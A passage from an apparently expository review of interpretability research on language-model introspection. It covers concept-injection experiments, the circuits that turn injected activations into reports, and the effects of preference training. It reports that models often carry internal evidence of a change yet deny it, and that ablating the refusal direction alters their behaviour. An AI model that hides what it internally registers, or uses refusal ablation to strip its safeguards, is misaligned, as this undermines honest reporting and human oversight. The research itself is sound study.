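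Concept injection largely avoids the problem because the experimenter alters the model's state directly, without training, so the model has no examples from which to learn a matching description. Morris and Plunkett called it the only experiment they knew of that effectively ruled out bypass.

This applies better to detecting an injection than to naming the concept, because steering makes a model more likely to mention the concept anyway, while the vector has no such obvious connection to the word "yes". Hahami and colleagues chose to study detection for this reason. But their results, published shortly after Morris and Plunkett's post, show that an injection in Llama 3.1 8B can raise the probability of "yes" for almost any question, so bypass could explain a "yes" in that model too. A comment on the post had raised a similar concern, that steering is a blunt and poorly understood tool and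 might produce a "yes" for some subtler reason.

Localisation is harder to explain this way. The same vector has to make the model answer "4" when it is in the fourth sentence and "7" when it is in the seventh. A fixed association between the vector and a word can't do that, so the answer must depend on where the altered state is.

The comment adds that causal bypass also happens in people, who often work out from theory what they must have felt. Occasional bypass therefore does not show that a system never introspects.

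### The argument for second-order representation

Suppose a model reported injections accurately, had no bias toward "yes" and could tell them apart from prompt manipulation. Singh and colleagues would still not conclude that it was introspecting in what they call the strong sense. Their argument goes as follows:

1. A system introspects in this sense only if some of its states represent something about its other states, for example that one of them is abnormal.
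2. Every computation in a transformer uses hidden states. A model that judges whether a review is positive reads its own hidden states to do so, and nobody calls that introspection. Depending on a hidden state is therefore not enough.
3. One state can vary reliably with another without representing it. A bimetallic strip bends as the temperature changes, but calling it a representation of temperature explains little unless some system uses it as one.
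4. A mechanism that merely varies with a state can still produce accurate reports about that state.
5. Accurate reports therefore cannot establish introspection in the strong sense, even when their cause is entirely internal.

To support the fourth step, Singh and colleagues describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of a state exceeds a threshold. In the earlier worked example, an injection increased the length of a state from 1 to about 4.12. If ordinary states stay below 2, a threshold of 2 catches every such injection without false positives. The rule is accurate and has an internal cause, but it does nothing more than compare two numbers. (In models that normalise a state before reading it, a block can't see its length directly, but a threshold on the activity along some direction would do the same job.)

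The example makes the fourth step hard to deny. The first and third are more disputable because they depend on what introspection and representation are. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. They have no direct test for representation, and their three-answer experiment is not meant to be one. A model could pass it by recognising a typical sign of injection, or might fail it despite having a real representation of its own state, because it did not know where the state came from.

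They say the case that a signal represents "my processing is abnormal" would be stronger if the signal responded to different kinds of abnormality and the model also used it for other purposes, such as hedging its answers. The signal should also track the abnormality itself and not just a cue that usually goes with it. For example, if a supposed detector of interventions responds to length, researchers could test it on long states that nobody has altered and on altered states of ordinary length.

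Their first suggestion makes the gaslight results harder to interpret. A model that reports both injections and prompted obsessions may be confusing two different things, or it may have a general representation of abnormal processing that covers both. Fornasiere and colleagues found a broad response to dropout and noise, as one would expect from a general representation, but a simple detector of unusual activity could also produce it.

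Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly can itself be a form of introspection. Under Lindsey's criteria, they say, a model that detects an internally caused change already has introspective access, provided that its report is grounded and internal and does not translate the change directly into an answer. They see anomaly detection as a possible first stage of metacognition. As evidence that the report is not a direct translation, they note that some attention heads can keep a model from reporting a position even when other heads supply information about it. They describe this evidence of metacognitive representation as indirect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also treats anomaly detection as a real ability, and its experiments support this view over shallower explanations.

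Much of this disagreement is about the definition of introspection, since people who agree on exactly how the mechanism works could still classify it differently. The threshold rule seems to meet Comșa and Shanahan's lightweight definition, because its report is accurate and caused by the state. Song and colleagues say that a shortcut to the value of a single neuron would intuitively not count, because that state is too low-level, and the length of a vector is arguably too low-level as well. The rule would fail Zou and colleagues' definition if it turned the change directly into an answer, but it might pass as the first stage of a longer process. Singh and colleagues would want evidence that the process represents the state as a state.

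Experiments can show whether models distinguish altered activations from strange prompts, whether equally disruptive noise triggers reports as well as a concept does, and whether a model uses the signal for anything besides the report. There is a hint of such use in Ferrara's Qwen model, whose stated confidence fell after an intervention even though it said that nothing had changed. But the intervention could have lowered its confidence by disrupting its computation. To rule that out, researchers would have to find the signal that indicates the change, block it, and see whether the model's confidence recovers.

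## The circuits that turn an altered state into a report

Two groups have searched open-weight models for the components that turn an injected vector into a report about it. In March 2026, Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, published *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which later became an ICML conference paper. They traced yes-or-no reports in Gemma3-27B mainly to MLPs. In September, Zou and colleagues traced reports of where a change occurred to small groups of attention heads in three smaller models.

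### Is there a single "yes" direction?

Macar and colleagues repeated Lindsey's main experiment with 500 concepts and 100 trials for each. They got the best results by adding four times the concept vector at layer 37 of 62. With these settings, the model reported an injection in 38.2 per cent of injection trials and in no control trials. Detection varied widely by concept. The model detected 55 concepts at least 90 per cent of the time and never detected 63 others. It did well with garlic, thunderstorms and scorpions, but failed with abstract concepts such as irony and karma and some concrete ones such as silk and pillows. Lindsey's Claude models, by contrast, did best with abstract nouns. The absence of false positives depends on the trial number in the prompt. The researchers numbered their trials from 1 to 10, and when they wrote "Trial 30" instead, the model reliably reported a thought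 about apples that nobody had injected.

Perhaps the model detects some concepts simply because their vectors point in a direction that makes it say "yes". On this view, it reports an injected vector $v$ whenever

$$w \cdot v > \theta$$

for some fixed direction $w$ and threshold $\theta$. To test this, the researchers split the concepts into 242 that the model detected at least 32 per cent of the time and 258 that it detected less often. They took the average difference between the two groups as the candidate direction. Then they divided each concept vector into a component along this direction and a remainder, and exchanged one part or the other with a concept from the opposite group. If only the candidate direction mattered, exchanging the component would reverse the results and exchanging the remainder would do nothing.

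| Concepts | Original vector | Component exchanged | Remainder exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Rarely detected | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

Both parts affected detection by similar amounts. The researchers could still have chosen the wrong direction, but their next test applies to every possible $w$. They subtracted one concept vector from another and injected the result, first as it was and then with its sign reversed. Without an injection, $v$ is zero and the model says "no", so $\theta$ cannot be negative. If $w \cdot v$ exceeds $\theta$, then $w \cdot (-v)$ is negative and cannot exceed $\theta$. Under the rule, the model can therefore detect at most one of the two vectors. Yet it detected both for 23.3 per cent of 1,000 pairs of often-detected concepts, and for 3.2 per cent of 1,000 pairs of rarely detected ones.

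A single "yes" direction therefore cannot explain all the reports, but it may explain some of them. A concept's position along the candidate direction predicts about 31 per cent of the variation in detection rates. The logit lens associates one end of the direction with "facts" and "knowledge" and the other with "confused" and "ambiguous". Steering the model along this direction makes its replies to ordinary prompts more assertive. Some concepts may be detected more often partly because their vectors make the model more assertive.

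### Evidence carriers and gates

To find the responsible components, Macar and colleagues replaced the output of one MLP at a time with its average output in runs without an injection. Replacing the output of the MLP in layer 45, at 73 per cent of the model's depth, lowered detection the most, from 39.0 to 24.2 per cent. They also copied outputs from injected runs into unaltered runs, and this MLP was the only component whose output clearly raised detection. Replacing the output of whole attention layers had little effect.

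They then examined the MLPs with transcoders, which are separately trained networks that imitate an MLP but split its work among many features, about 262,000 per layer in this study. These features are usually easier to interpret than the MLP's own neurons.

The researchers selected the 200 features that, just before the reply, pushed the answer most strongly from "Yes" toward "No", and called them gates. In ordinary text, the highest-ranked gate responds to words that come just before an emphatic "no", as in "a resounding NO". Another responds before phrases such as "look no further". The gates are typically most active when there is no injection. Their activity falls as the injected vector gets stronger in either direction, so a graph of activity against strength is shaped like an upside-down V.

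One transcoder feature cannot produce this shape by itself, because as a vector gets stronger in one direction, the feature's response can only rise or only fall. The researchers therefore looked for earlier features that respond to disturbances in different directions and suppress the gates. They called these evidence carriers. In simplified form, the activity of a gate is

$$g(x) = \max\Big(0,\; g_0 - \sum_k c_k \max(0,\, w_k \cdot x)\Big)$$

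where $x$ is the disturbance, $g_0$ is the gate's activity at rest, $w_k$ is the direction to which carrier $k$ responds and $c_k$ is how strongly it suppresses the gate. Suppose that $g_0$ is 2,000 and that two carriers respond to opposite directions, each with $c_k = 300$. A disturbance of 4 in either direction activates one of the carriers and lowers the gate to $2{,}000 - 300 \times 4 = 800$. With enough carriers, disturbances in many different directions can lower the same gate.

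The researchers found hundreds of thousands of carriers, most of them in the layers just after the injection. Some carriers match the injected concept. For example, a feature for geological terms responds to "granite". Others respond to interjections and informal transitions, regardless of the injected concept. For six example concepts, removing the carriers' response to the injection roughly doubled the activity of the highest-ranked gate. Doing the same to features only weakly linked to the gate left its activity almost unchanged.

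The middle column of the table below shows what happened to detection when the researchers reset a group of features to their values without an injection. The last column shows what happened when they copied the features' values from an injected run into a run without an injection.

| Features | Detection after resetting them | Detection after copying them |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 200 gates | fell from 39.5% to 10.1% | up to 25.1% |
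| 441,000 evidence carriers | fell from 38.6% to 13.8% | about 10.5% |
| 200 features that most favour "Yes" | hardly changed | close to zero |

The model therefore seems to say "yes" mainly because the injection weakens a default "no". The features that favour "yes" also react to the injection, but they do not drive the answer. This does not fully rule out a general push toward "yes", because the gates are associated with "no" in all kinds of text. Suppressing them might also change the answers to questions unrelated to injected thoughts. Researchers could test this directly by injecting the same vectors while asking such questions and measuring how much the gates' activity falls.

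The highest-ranked gate's activity also only weakly predicts which concepts the model will detect. Its correlation with detection is −0.23, which accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation. Carriers suppress this gate even for "monuments", which the model never detected, though they suppress it less for such concepts.

To study naming separately from detection, the researchers began the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and let it finish the sentence. Detection was best when they injected the vector in the middle layers, but naming kept improving toward the late layers, where little processing remains before the vector becomes a word. Resetting the gates cut detection by about three quarters but lowered correct naming only from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent. Resetting the carriers lowered it further, to 38.3 per cent, as expected if many of them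 carry information about the concept. Because the two tasks use largely separate machinery, a model can detect an injection and still guess the wrong concept, such as "apple", as Lederman and Mahowald's models did.

Detection can also be more linear in a model trained for it. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), Rivera and Africa fine-tuned a model to report steering and found that its layers gradually rotate different injected vectors toward a shared direction. They predicted the rotated vector with an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus a constant. When they added this prediction at layer 41, the probability of detection was 0.503, about the same as when the original vector passed through the earlier layers. Adding the original vector at layer 41 gave 0.326, little more than the 0.309 for random noise.

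### How a model reports the altered position

Zou and colleagues asked models to locate an injection instead of naming the concept. Their prompt lists ten words with labels, such as "TOKEN 0: assess TOKEN 1: explore". They injected a concept vector at one of these words, or at none, and asked for the label of the affected word or "none". They took the allowed option with the highest score at the first output position as the model's answer, so the model could not use its own reply as a clue and they did not need another model to grade the answers.

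The labels were digits, letters or number words, each in normal or shuffled order. Averaged over these six versions, the results were:

| Model | Correct position, altered trials | "None", unaltered trials |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 per cent of the time. These scores are for concepts that the researchers had selected because the models located them well. Accuracy also varied a lot between versions. With shuffled digits, Llama named a position in 26 of 30 unaltered prompts. As a control, the researchers left the activations alone and replaced one of the listed words with the concept word. The models picked that position in only 1 to 11 per cent of trials, so an out-of-place word does not explain the results.

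At the final position of the prompt, trials that would end in "none" begin to separate from the others in the middle layers. Somewhat later, information about which word was altered becomes much clearer within a single layer (24 of 36 in Qwen, 17 of 32 in Llama and 29 of 48 in Gemma). The researchers therefore searched for two kinds of attention head, one that affects whether the model names a position and one that affects which position it names.

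The researchers trained a selection mask to find the heads that affect whether a model names a position or answers "none". It picked the 32 middle-layer heads whose outputs had the largest combined effect on this choice when swapped between altered and unaltered runs. The researchers call these *gate heads*, and they make up 3 to 4 per cent of each model's heads. Resetting the gate heads in altered runs to their unaltered outputs raised the share of "none" answers from 38 to 82 per cent in Qwen, from 25 to 61 per cent in Llama and from 24 to 81 per cent in Gemma. Random sets of 32 heads from the same layers had smaller effects.

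The researchers trained one mask to suppress reports and another to produce them in unaltered runs. In each model, the two masks share only 16 to 18 heads. The selected heads clearly influence the report, but other sets of heads might work about as well.

To find the heads involved in choosing the position, the researchers reset one head at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. Resetting most heads made almost no difference. The largest drops came from one head in Llama and two each in Qwen and Gemma, all in the layer where the position becomes clear. The researchers call these heads *router heads*.

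### Reading the position from the next token

When the researchers alter a word, the router heads at the end of the prompt attend more to the token right after it than to the word itself. In one Qwen example, the altered word is "suppress", labeled 5, and the heads attend to the next token, the "TOKEN" that begins label 6.

The researchers did not alter the token after "suppress", so its state can differ from an unaltered run only because attention in lower layers brought information from "suppress". The router heads in layer 24 then read this changed state from the end of the prompt and pass the information on to the answer. In Qwen the injection is at layer 3, which leaves about twenty layers in which the information can reach the next token and be processed before the router heads read it. The trained model therefore uses one of the indirect attention routes that the architecture allows.

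The researchers then forced the router heads to attend only to the token after a different, unaltered word. Qwen named that word in 63 per cent of trials and the altered one in only 2 per cent. For Llama the figures were 70 and 4 per cent. The router heads therefore do not need a trace of the injection at the token they attend to. Most likely the injection changes where these heads attend, and the value vector there supplies the position. The effect was weaker in Gemma, which named the unaltered word in 36 per cent of trials and the altered one in 28 per cent, so some of its information about the position probably takes another path.

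To see how the two groups of heads work together, the researchers copied the heads' outputs from altered runs into unaltered ones. The table shows how often the models then named any position.

| Heads with outputs from an altered run | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| Router heads only | 14.1% | 42.7% | 9.8% |
| Gate heads only | 36.2% | 67.7% | 42.7% |
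| Both | 50.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |

Changing the router heads alone has little effect, while changing the gate heads alone makes the models name a position much more often. The researchers also combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with one word altered with the router heads' outputs from a run with a different word altered. The models named the router heads' word in 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the gate heads' word in 3 to 5 per cent. The two groups' roles are not fully separate, because adding the router heads' outputs to those of the gate heads also makes reports more frequent.

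### Why models locate some concepts better than others

An injection can change an attention score through the key at an earlier position or through the query at the current one. Zou and colleagues write the change in the score for position $t$ as

$$\Delta s_t = \frac{\Delta k_t \cdot q' + k_t \cdot \Delta q}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

where $k_t$ is the key without the injection, $q'$ is the query with it, and $\Delta k_t$ and $\Delta q$ are the changes that the injection causes. In the gate heads, removing the part that comes from changed keys lowers accuracy more than removing the part from the changed query.

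The researchers then compared concepts that the models located well with those they located badly. The main component of the key change was only 8 to 22 per cent larger for the well-located concepts, but it matched the query 20 to 80 per cent better, and the score for the token after the altered word rose 1.8 to 5.3 times as much. Whether a model reports a change therefore seems to depend more on how well the change matches its heads' queries than on how large the change is. This could also explain why random vectors of the same length had so little effect in this task.

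Altered values change each gate head's output, and the researchers also removed the five main components of that change. For well-located concepts with ordered digit labels, accuracy fell from 48 to 5 per cent in Qwen and from 84 to 14 per cent in Gemma. In Llama it fell only from 69 to 57 per cent, so Llama must rely heavily on other signals.

### How the two accounts compare

In both studies, the model answers negatively unless an injection overcomes that default. Both also find that deciding whether to report a change is largely separate from working out its content, whether that is a concept or a position. But the studies use the word "gate" in nearly opposite ways. The gate features in Gemma3-27B are active without an injection and keep the answer at "No", while the gate heads in the smaller models pass on a signal from the injection that makes the model more likely to name a position.

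The findings on attention seem to conflict, since Macar and colleagues found no single head that mattered much. The difference between the tasks can explain most of this. Macar and colleagues followed Lindsey's procedure, in which an MLP can respond directly to the vector where the reply begins, whereas in Zou and colleagues' task only attention can carry information forward from the altered word. Zou and colleagues did not study MLPs, so their gate heads might feed into an MLP stage like the one in Gemma3-27B. Running both analyses on the same model and task would show whether they do.

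Zou and colleagues object that the earlier study's transcoder features may not match the model's own computation, and that a language model had to grade the free-form answers. The first objection applies to the evidence carriers and gate features, but not to the finding about layer 45, which came from replacing the output of the model's own MLP. Zou and colleagues worked with actual model components and found the same pattern in three model families. But they tested only one injection layer and strength per model, and they don't know whether the same heads contribute to free-form reports.

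### A second-order representation or an alarm

Both circuits are fairly close to the simple anomaly detector Lindsey suggested. Neither study found anything like the far more general mechanism Lindsey also considered, in which a model keeps "a global representation" of its thoughts and can answer arbitrary questions about them. The conference summary of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a "limited but mechanistically grounded ability" to recognise some internal changes.

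A specialised alarm could have this ability without the second-order representation that *Can LLMs Introspect?* requires for introspection in the strong sense. Zou and colleagues count the gate heads' ability to block a report as indirect evidence of metacognition, but a smoke alarm with a mute button can also block its own report. The gate features are not good candidates for a second-order representation either, because in ordinary text they mainly signal an upcoming "no".

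A steering experiment by Macar and colleagues offers a better candidate. When they steered Gemma along the average difference between often-detected and rarely detected concept vectors, its replies to ordinary prompts sounded more assertive but no more surprised. They then calculated the same difference from the model's states at layer 45, after several layers had processed the injection. Steering along this direction also made the replies sound much more surprised. They suggest that by layer 45 the model has added a signal of novelty that the concept vectors lack. Such a signal would affect more than the model's answers about injected thoughts, as Singh and colleagues would expect of a real representation of abnormal processing.

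A simpler possibility is that the direction at layer 45 only prepares an excited opening, since Gemma's successful reports can begin with exclamations such as "Oh... oh wow". Researchers could test this by steering along that direction while Gemma answers factual questions with a single word and a confidence rating. If Gemma's confidence fell while its accuracy stayed the same, a tendency to exclaim would be a poor explanation.

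## Why detected changes often go unreported

In Gemma3-27B, the gate features keep the answer at "No" until an injection weakens them, so a model can process evidence of a change and still deny it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues looked for such unreported evidence in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model that almost always denies having received a concept. Their experiment, first published in February 2026, is also the most direct test of whether a model can use altered keys and values from earlier in a conversation.

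### A test that leaves only the cache

The experimenters inject a concept only during the first exchange, so only the cache can carry it to the later question. In that exchange, the user message describes the experiment, and the prefilled reply is an empty pair of curly brackets. After the question, the experimenters begin the model's answer with "The answer is" and measure the probability that the next word is "yes". They tested nine concepts, from cats and bread to truth and death, and made each concept's vector ten times with different random seeds.

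With a plain prompt, the injection barely changed the probability of "yes" (from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent), and detecting that change by sampling answers would take tens of thousands of samples. Yet the logit lens showed a strong preference for "yes" that fell only in the last two or three layers. The gap between injected and unaltered runs was widest at layers 58 to 62, where "yes" had nearly all the probability with the most helpful prompts. The preference also fell late in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B.

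Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. When the model coherently denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but it dropped in the late layers. For ordinary questions whose answer is no, the injection lowered this ratio, so a general push toward "yes" can't explain the rise.

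In *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, the blog post that led to the Qwen study, vgel reported that "yes" also rose somewhat after layer 52 in runs without any injection, and that the last two layers lowered it in those runs too. The last layers therefore suppress false reports as well as correct ones, which may help the model avoid false alarms. vgel also warns that the logit lens can mislead.

### How much the late layers carry about the concept

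A second test suggests that the fall isn't only a matter of denial. When the model had to pick the injected concept from a numbered list, the list also offered "no injection". The experimenters dropped that option, rescaled the probabilities of the other numbers and calculated the mutual information, which measures how much the model's choice reveals about the injected concept:

$$I = \sum_{i,j} P(i,j)\,\log_2 \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

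Here $P(i,j)$ is the probability that concept $i$ was injected and the model chose concept $j$, while $P(i)$ and $P(j)$ are the overall probabilities of that injection and that choice. If the choice is independent of the injection, $P(i,j)$ equals $P(i)P(j)$, so every logarithm is zero and the total is zero. The total reaches its maximum of 3.17 bits when each concept always leads to a different choice. A model that reliably sorted the concepts into three groups of three but couldn't distinguish concepts within a group would score $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits.

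The 1.66 bits mentioned earlier, slightly more than such a sorting would give, came from the best of 24 prompts, and the worst gave 0.52. These figures measure how much the model's answers reveal about the injected concept, so even a wrong answer can add to them if the model gives it consistently. With one prompt, which scored 1.05 bits, the model chose "truth" in 95.6 per cent of the trials where truth was injected, but it also chose "truth" in about a third of all trials. It chose "love" in only 38.9 per cent of the trials where love was injected, but in just 4.8 per cent of all trials, so that answer was better evidence of the injected concept.

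Information about the concept also peaks at layers 61 and 62 and falls in the last two layers. The calculation covers only the nine concepts and leaves out "no injection", so a layer that only pushed the model toward denial would not necessarily reduce this information. The last layers may have a more general effect, or the lens may be unreliable there. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not intervene on these layers or identify the components responsible. It would help to know whether the same layers also weaken equally strong preferences on questions unrelated to introspection.

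### Does an explanation help?

The 24 prompts combine four descriptions of the intervention with six choices of background text. One description accurately presents the intervention as injecting concepts into activations. Another wrongly presents it as fine-tuning the weights, a third vaguely as making a concept "more salient", and the fourth is a poetic passage about echoes. The background choices are the explanation of information flow drawn from Janus and Lindsey, meaningless Latin filler, separate texts about salience, gardening and the history of human introspection, and no text.

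With the accurate description, the explanation raised "yes" to 39.9 per cent with an injection and 0.8 per cent without one, so it did more than make the model more likely to say "yes" in general. It also increased the effect of the injection, which adds about 0.4 logits to "yes" without the explanation and about 4.4 logits with it. If the explanation had only raised the starting point from 0.2 to 0.8 per cent, and the injection had still added 0.4 logits, "yes" would have reached only about 1.2 per cent.

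To compare prompts fairly, the researchers averaged the probability of "yes" on injected trials and of "no" on unaltered ones. This balanced accuracy is 50 per cent for guessing, and for the case just described it is $(39.9 + 99.2)/2 \approx 69.6$ per cent. With the accurate description, the three models reacted differently to the explanation:

| Model | No background text | With the explanation |
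|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

In the 32B Qwen model, no background text other than the explanation raised accuracy above 57 per cent, so neither an encouraging tone nor the topic of introspection was enough. In the 72B model, every text raised accuracy to at least 79 per cent, and at least one did better than the explanation.

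Llama did worse with the explanation mainly because it then claimed an injection in 97 per cent of unaltered trials. Its accuracy of 37.9 per cent implies it said "yes" in about 73 per cent of injected trials, so the injection made it less likely to say "yes". This fits the suggestion in *Introspection or entropy?* that an injection makes a model less sure of the answer it was already going to give. But the 32B Qwen model is a counterexample. With the accurate description and the text about salience, it said "yes" 47 per cent of the time without an injection and 30 per cent with one. Greater uncertainty wouldn't move that rate further from 50 per cent.

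The highest accuracy in the 32B model, 84 per cent, came from the vague description and the Latin filler. Even with no background text, the vague description reached 68 per cent. So the model can use what its attention retrieves without an explanation of how attention works. More plausibly, the explanation makes "yes" an acceptable answer to a question the model would otherwise reject.

The vague question is also different and probably easier. A model asked whether some concept seems "particularly salient" right now could answer correctly because cats are prominent in its activations, without detecting that anyone put them there, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge. The 84 per cent is therefore good evidence that the concept survives in the cache and affects the answer, but it is weaker evidence of the model detecting an alteration than the 69.6 per cent is.

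Small errors in the prompt matter too. vgel mistakenly told the model that the concept was only between the brackets of the prefilled reply, when it was in the whole first exchange. With this error, "yes" fell from 53 to 22 per cent for the "cat" vector, while false positives rose from 0.8 to 3.3 per cent. Keeping the correct location but replacing the explanation with filler of the same length lowered "yes" to 4 per cent.

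The choice of layers also made a large difference. vgel searched for the range that made the model most likely to report "cat" and chose layers 18 to 33. With the vector in these layers, "yes" rose to 89 per cent for "cat" and from 20 to 73 per cent for "bread", which is the fairer test because it played no part in the search. The model also stopped talking about cats or bread when asked what it was thinking about, so detecting an injection does not depend on a tendency to mention the concept.

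Some models are less sensitive to wording. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues tried seven versions of their prompt on Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B. With three of the versions, both models detected injections at moderate rates and without false positives. One of those three told the models that injections were rare and asked them to be cautious. Both models did worse when the prompt gave hints about what an injection might feel like or didn't mention injections.

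### Detection appears with preference training

A model's denials can conceal an ability to detect injections only if the model has that ability, so explaining them depends partly on when in training it appears. The base version of Gemma3-27B gave answers that did not distinguish injected trials from unaltered ones at strengths up to 4. It reported detecting an injection in 39.5 to 41.7 per cent of injected trials and 42.3 per cent of unaltered ones.

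Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B after each stage of training. The base model made many false claims of detection, as did the version after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. False positives fell to about zero, with a moderate detection rate, only after preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of responses to make the better one more likely relative to the worse.

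The researchers then trained the fine-tuned version on 5,000 examples in several ways. The table shows the detection rate minus the false positive rate, so zero means the model cannot tell injected trials from unaltered ones.

| Further training of the fine-tuned OLMo model | Detection minus false positives |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 points |
| Imitating the better responses | −13.5 points |
| Preference pairs | +14.4 points |
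| Preference pairs, better and worse assigned at random | +0.6 points |
| Preference pairs, better and worse exchanged | −21.8 points |

The contrast between better and worse responses is evidently necessary, because training the model to imitate the same good responses did not improve detection. Preference training also worked when applied directly to the base model, without fine-tuning first, though less well (+8.4 points).

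The subject of the examples mattered much less. Training on pairs about only code or only mathematics still produced some detection. Among single subjects, multilingual pairs gave the highest score (+14.9) and safety pairs the lowest (+3.8). A model can apparently acquire this ability without seeing examples about its own inner workings. Macar and colleagues did not find out what preference training changes inside the model to produce it.

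The negative scores are harder to interpret. The fine-tuned model claimed an injection less often when there was one than when there wasn't, which could mean that the injection affected its answer, but in the wrong direction. However, strong injections also garble some replies, and the grader counts those as denials, which would lower the detection rate even if the model's judgement were unaffected.

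The effects are also modest. After the standard preference training, the OLMo model both detected and named the concept in only 7 per cent of injected trials. When the researchers applied their own preference training to the Gemma base model, it scored 4.6 points at best, compared with 38.2 for Google's released model. Google's post-training must therefore contribute something that the researchers' training lacks.

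### Refusal and a single trained vector

Post-training also seems to suppress detection. A model's refusal of harmful requests depends largely on one direction in its activations, the refusal direction. Removing this direction from Gemma3-27B raised the share of injections it detected from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and raised false positives from 0 to 7.3 per cent. The share of trials in which it also named the concept rose from 4.6 to 24.1 per cent. These trials used a weaker injection than the one behind the 38.2 per cent mentioned above, so the figures are not directly comparable.

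Removing a random direction to the same extent generally gave no improvement. In four other models, removing the refusal direction helped too, but by very different amounts. OLMo-3.1-32B gained 14.6 points at its best setting but almost nothing on average at the strength used for Gemma.

Macar and colleagues suggest that models learn to deny having thoughts or internal states as part of learning to refuse. Further support comes from five models they trained on preference pairs in which the better response claimed some functional counterpart of an internal state and the worse one denied it. At the same injection strength, all five detected more injections, and false positives stayed near zero. The improvement came from the affirmation rather than from a more expressive or cautious style, since pairs that favoured emotional language produced many more false claims and pairs that favoured tentative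 language had no effect.

The researchers got an even larger gain by training one vector and adding it at layer 29 of Gemma on every trial, with or without an injection. On 100 concepts not used in training, detection rose by 74.7 points and detection with correct naming by 54.7, with no false positives. Because the vector is always the same, it contains no information about whether a given trial has an injection. That information must come from signals the rest of the network already computes, and the vector makes the model act on them.

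The gain did not extend to other kinds of self-knowledge. With the vector, Gemma recognised words that someone else had inserted into its output in 16.1 per cent of cases, down from 36.3. In another test, the researchers added a hint to multiple-choice questions and measured how often the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint when the hint had changed its answer. That share fell from 37.5 to 21.5 per cent on one benchmark and from 44.6 to 19.4 per cent on another. The answers in these tests were also about half as long. The vector seems to make the model more assertive, which helps when the model is held back by reluctance to say "yes" but hurts when the task calls for longer or more careful reasoning.

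### Where the "no" comes from

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest three possible explanations but did not test them. Post-training may have taught the model to deny unusual abilities, pretraining may have made claims of introspection by an AI seem unlikely, or the model may answer unfamiliar questions with a cautious "no".

Learned denial is the best-supported explanation, at least in Gemma, where removing the refusal direction and rewarding affirmations both raised detection. It cannot be the only cause, because base models have no such training and still fail. The refusal direction is also distinct from the default "no", since the gate features in Gemma behave much the same after its removal. Post-training apparently gives a model both a way to detect injections and a tendency not to report them.

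*All Quiet on the Neural Front* found that removing a trained denial did not help Qwen models report an injected pain state. It used a published add-on that undoes their habit of saying that, as an AI, they do not feel. With the add-on, the 7-billion-parameter model more often answered that something non-emotional had pushed it, but this happened both with and without an injection. The 32-billion-parameter model named the injected pain in none of 2,880 trials.

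In the smaller models without the add-on, a probe could still identify the injected state at the last layer, with a balanced accuracy of 99.5 per cent in Llama and 84 per cent in Qwen. The information had reached the end of the network, but the output did not favour the word "pain". Perhaps the models don't connect this state with that word. When the experimenters steered a model with the pain vector and had it complete "I feel:", it often mentioned guilt or shame but never physical pain.

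Pretraining expectations seem less likely to be the main cause, because a base model that reports an injection in 42 per cent of unaltered trials has no strong tendency to answer "no". Pretraining could still teach a model what AI assistants usually say about themselves, and post-training could then strengthen that expectation. Models may also answer "no" because the question is unfamiliar. This fits the success of the vague question, which is closer to something a person might ask, but it doesn't fit well with Llama answering "yes" nearly every time after reading the explanation.

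A change can also go unreported because the model attributes it to something else. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B rarely reported an injected thought while looking at a picture of an unrelated object. To find out at which layers the picture interferes, they replaced the internal states at the image positions with those from a plain grey image, starting at different layers. With replacement from layer 5 or 15 onward, the model reported and named the thought without claiming to see it in about 33 per cent of trials, nearly as often as with a grey image throughout. From layer 25 onward, the rate was at most 2.7 per cent, and in 69 to 77 per cent of trials the model said that it could see the concept in the picture. Misattribution can explain those trials without assuming that the model is reluctant to claim inner states.

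### How base models can locate a change without detecting one

Rubin and colleagues found that an OLMo base model picked the altered sentence out of nine in almost 90 per cent of trials. This seems to conflict with the finding that base models fail at yes-or-no detection, but Rubin and colleagues point out that their task does not test when yes-or-no detection emerges.

A bias toward answering "yes" would not by itself explain why base models fail to detect injections. A model with that bias would still answer "yes" more often on injected trials if it were using a signal from the injection. The Gemma base model claimed an injection in 42 per cent of unaltered trials and no more often in injected trials, so the signal seems not to have influenced its answers at all.

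In the nine-sentence task, the eight unaltered sentences give the model a baseline for its states in that prompt, so it only has to find the sentence whose states differ most. A yes-or-no question provides no such baseline, so the model must have some other standard of what is normal and must connect a departure from that standard with the word "yes".

The best evidence for this explanation comes from a single OLMo base model. Fornasiere and colleagues found that it could identify which of two sentences they had disturbed but, when given only one, could not detect whether they had disturbed it. Post-training does not always close this gap. The post-trained Llama 3.1 8B could also locate injections, but they moved its answer toward "yes" just as much on factual questions as on questions about the injection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* also reports this shift.

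Preference training may create the missing connection between detecting a change and reporting it by teaching the model to answer with a firm "no" that evidence of one can override. In the base model, Gemma's main gate feature responds much more weakly to an injection.

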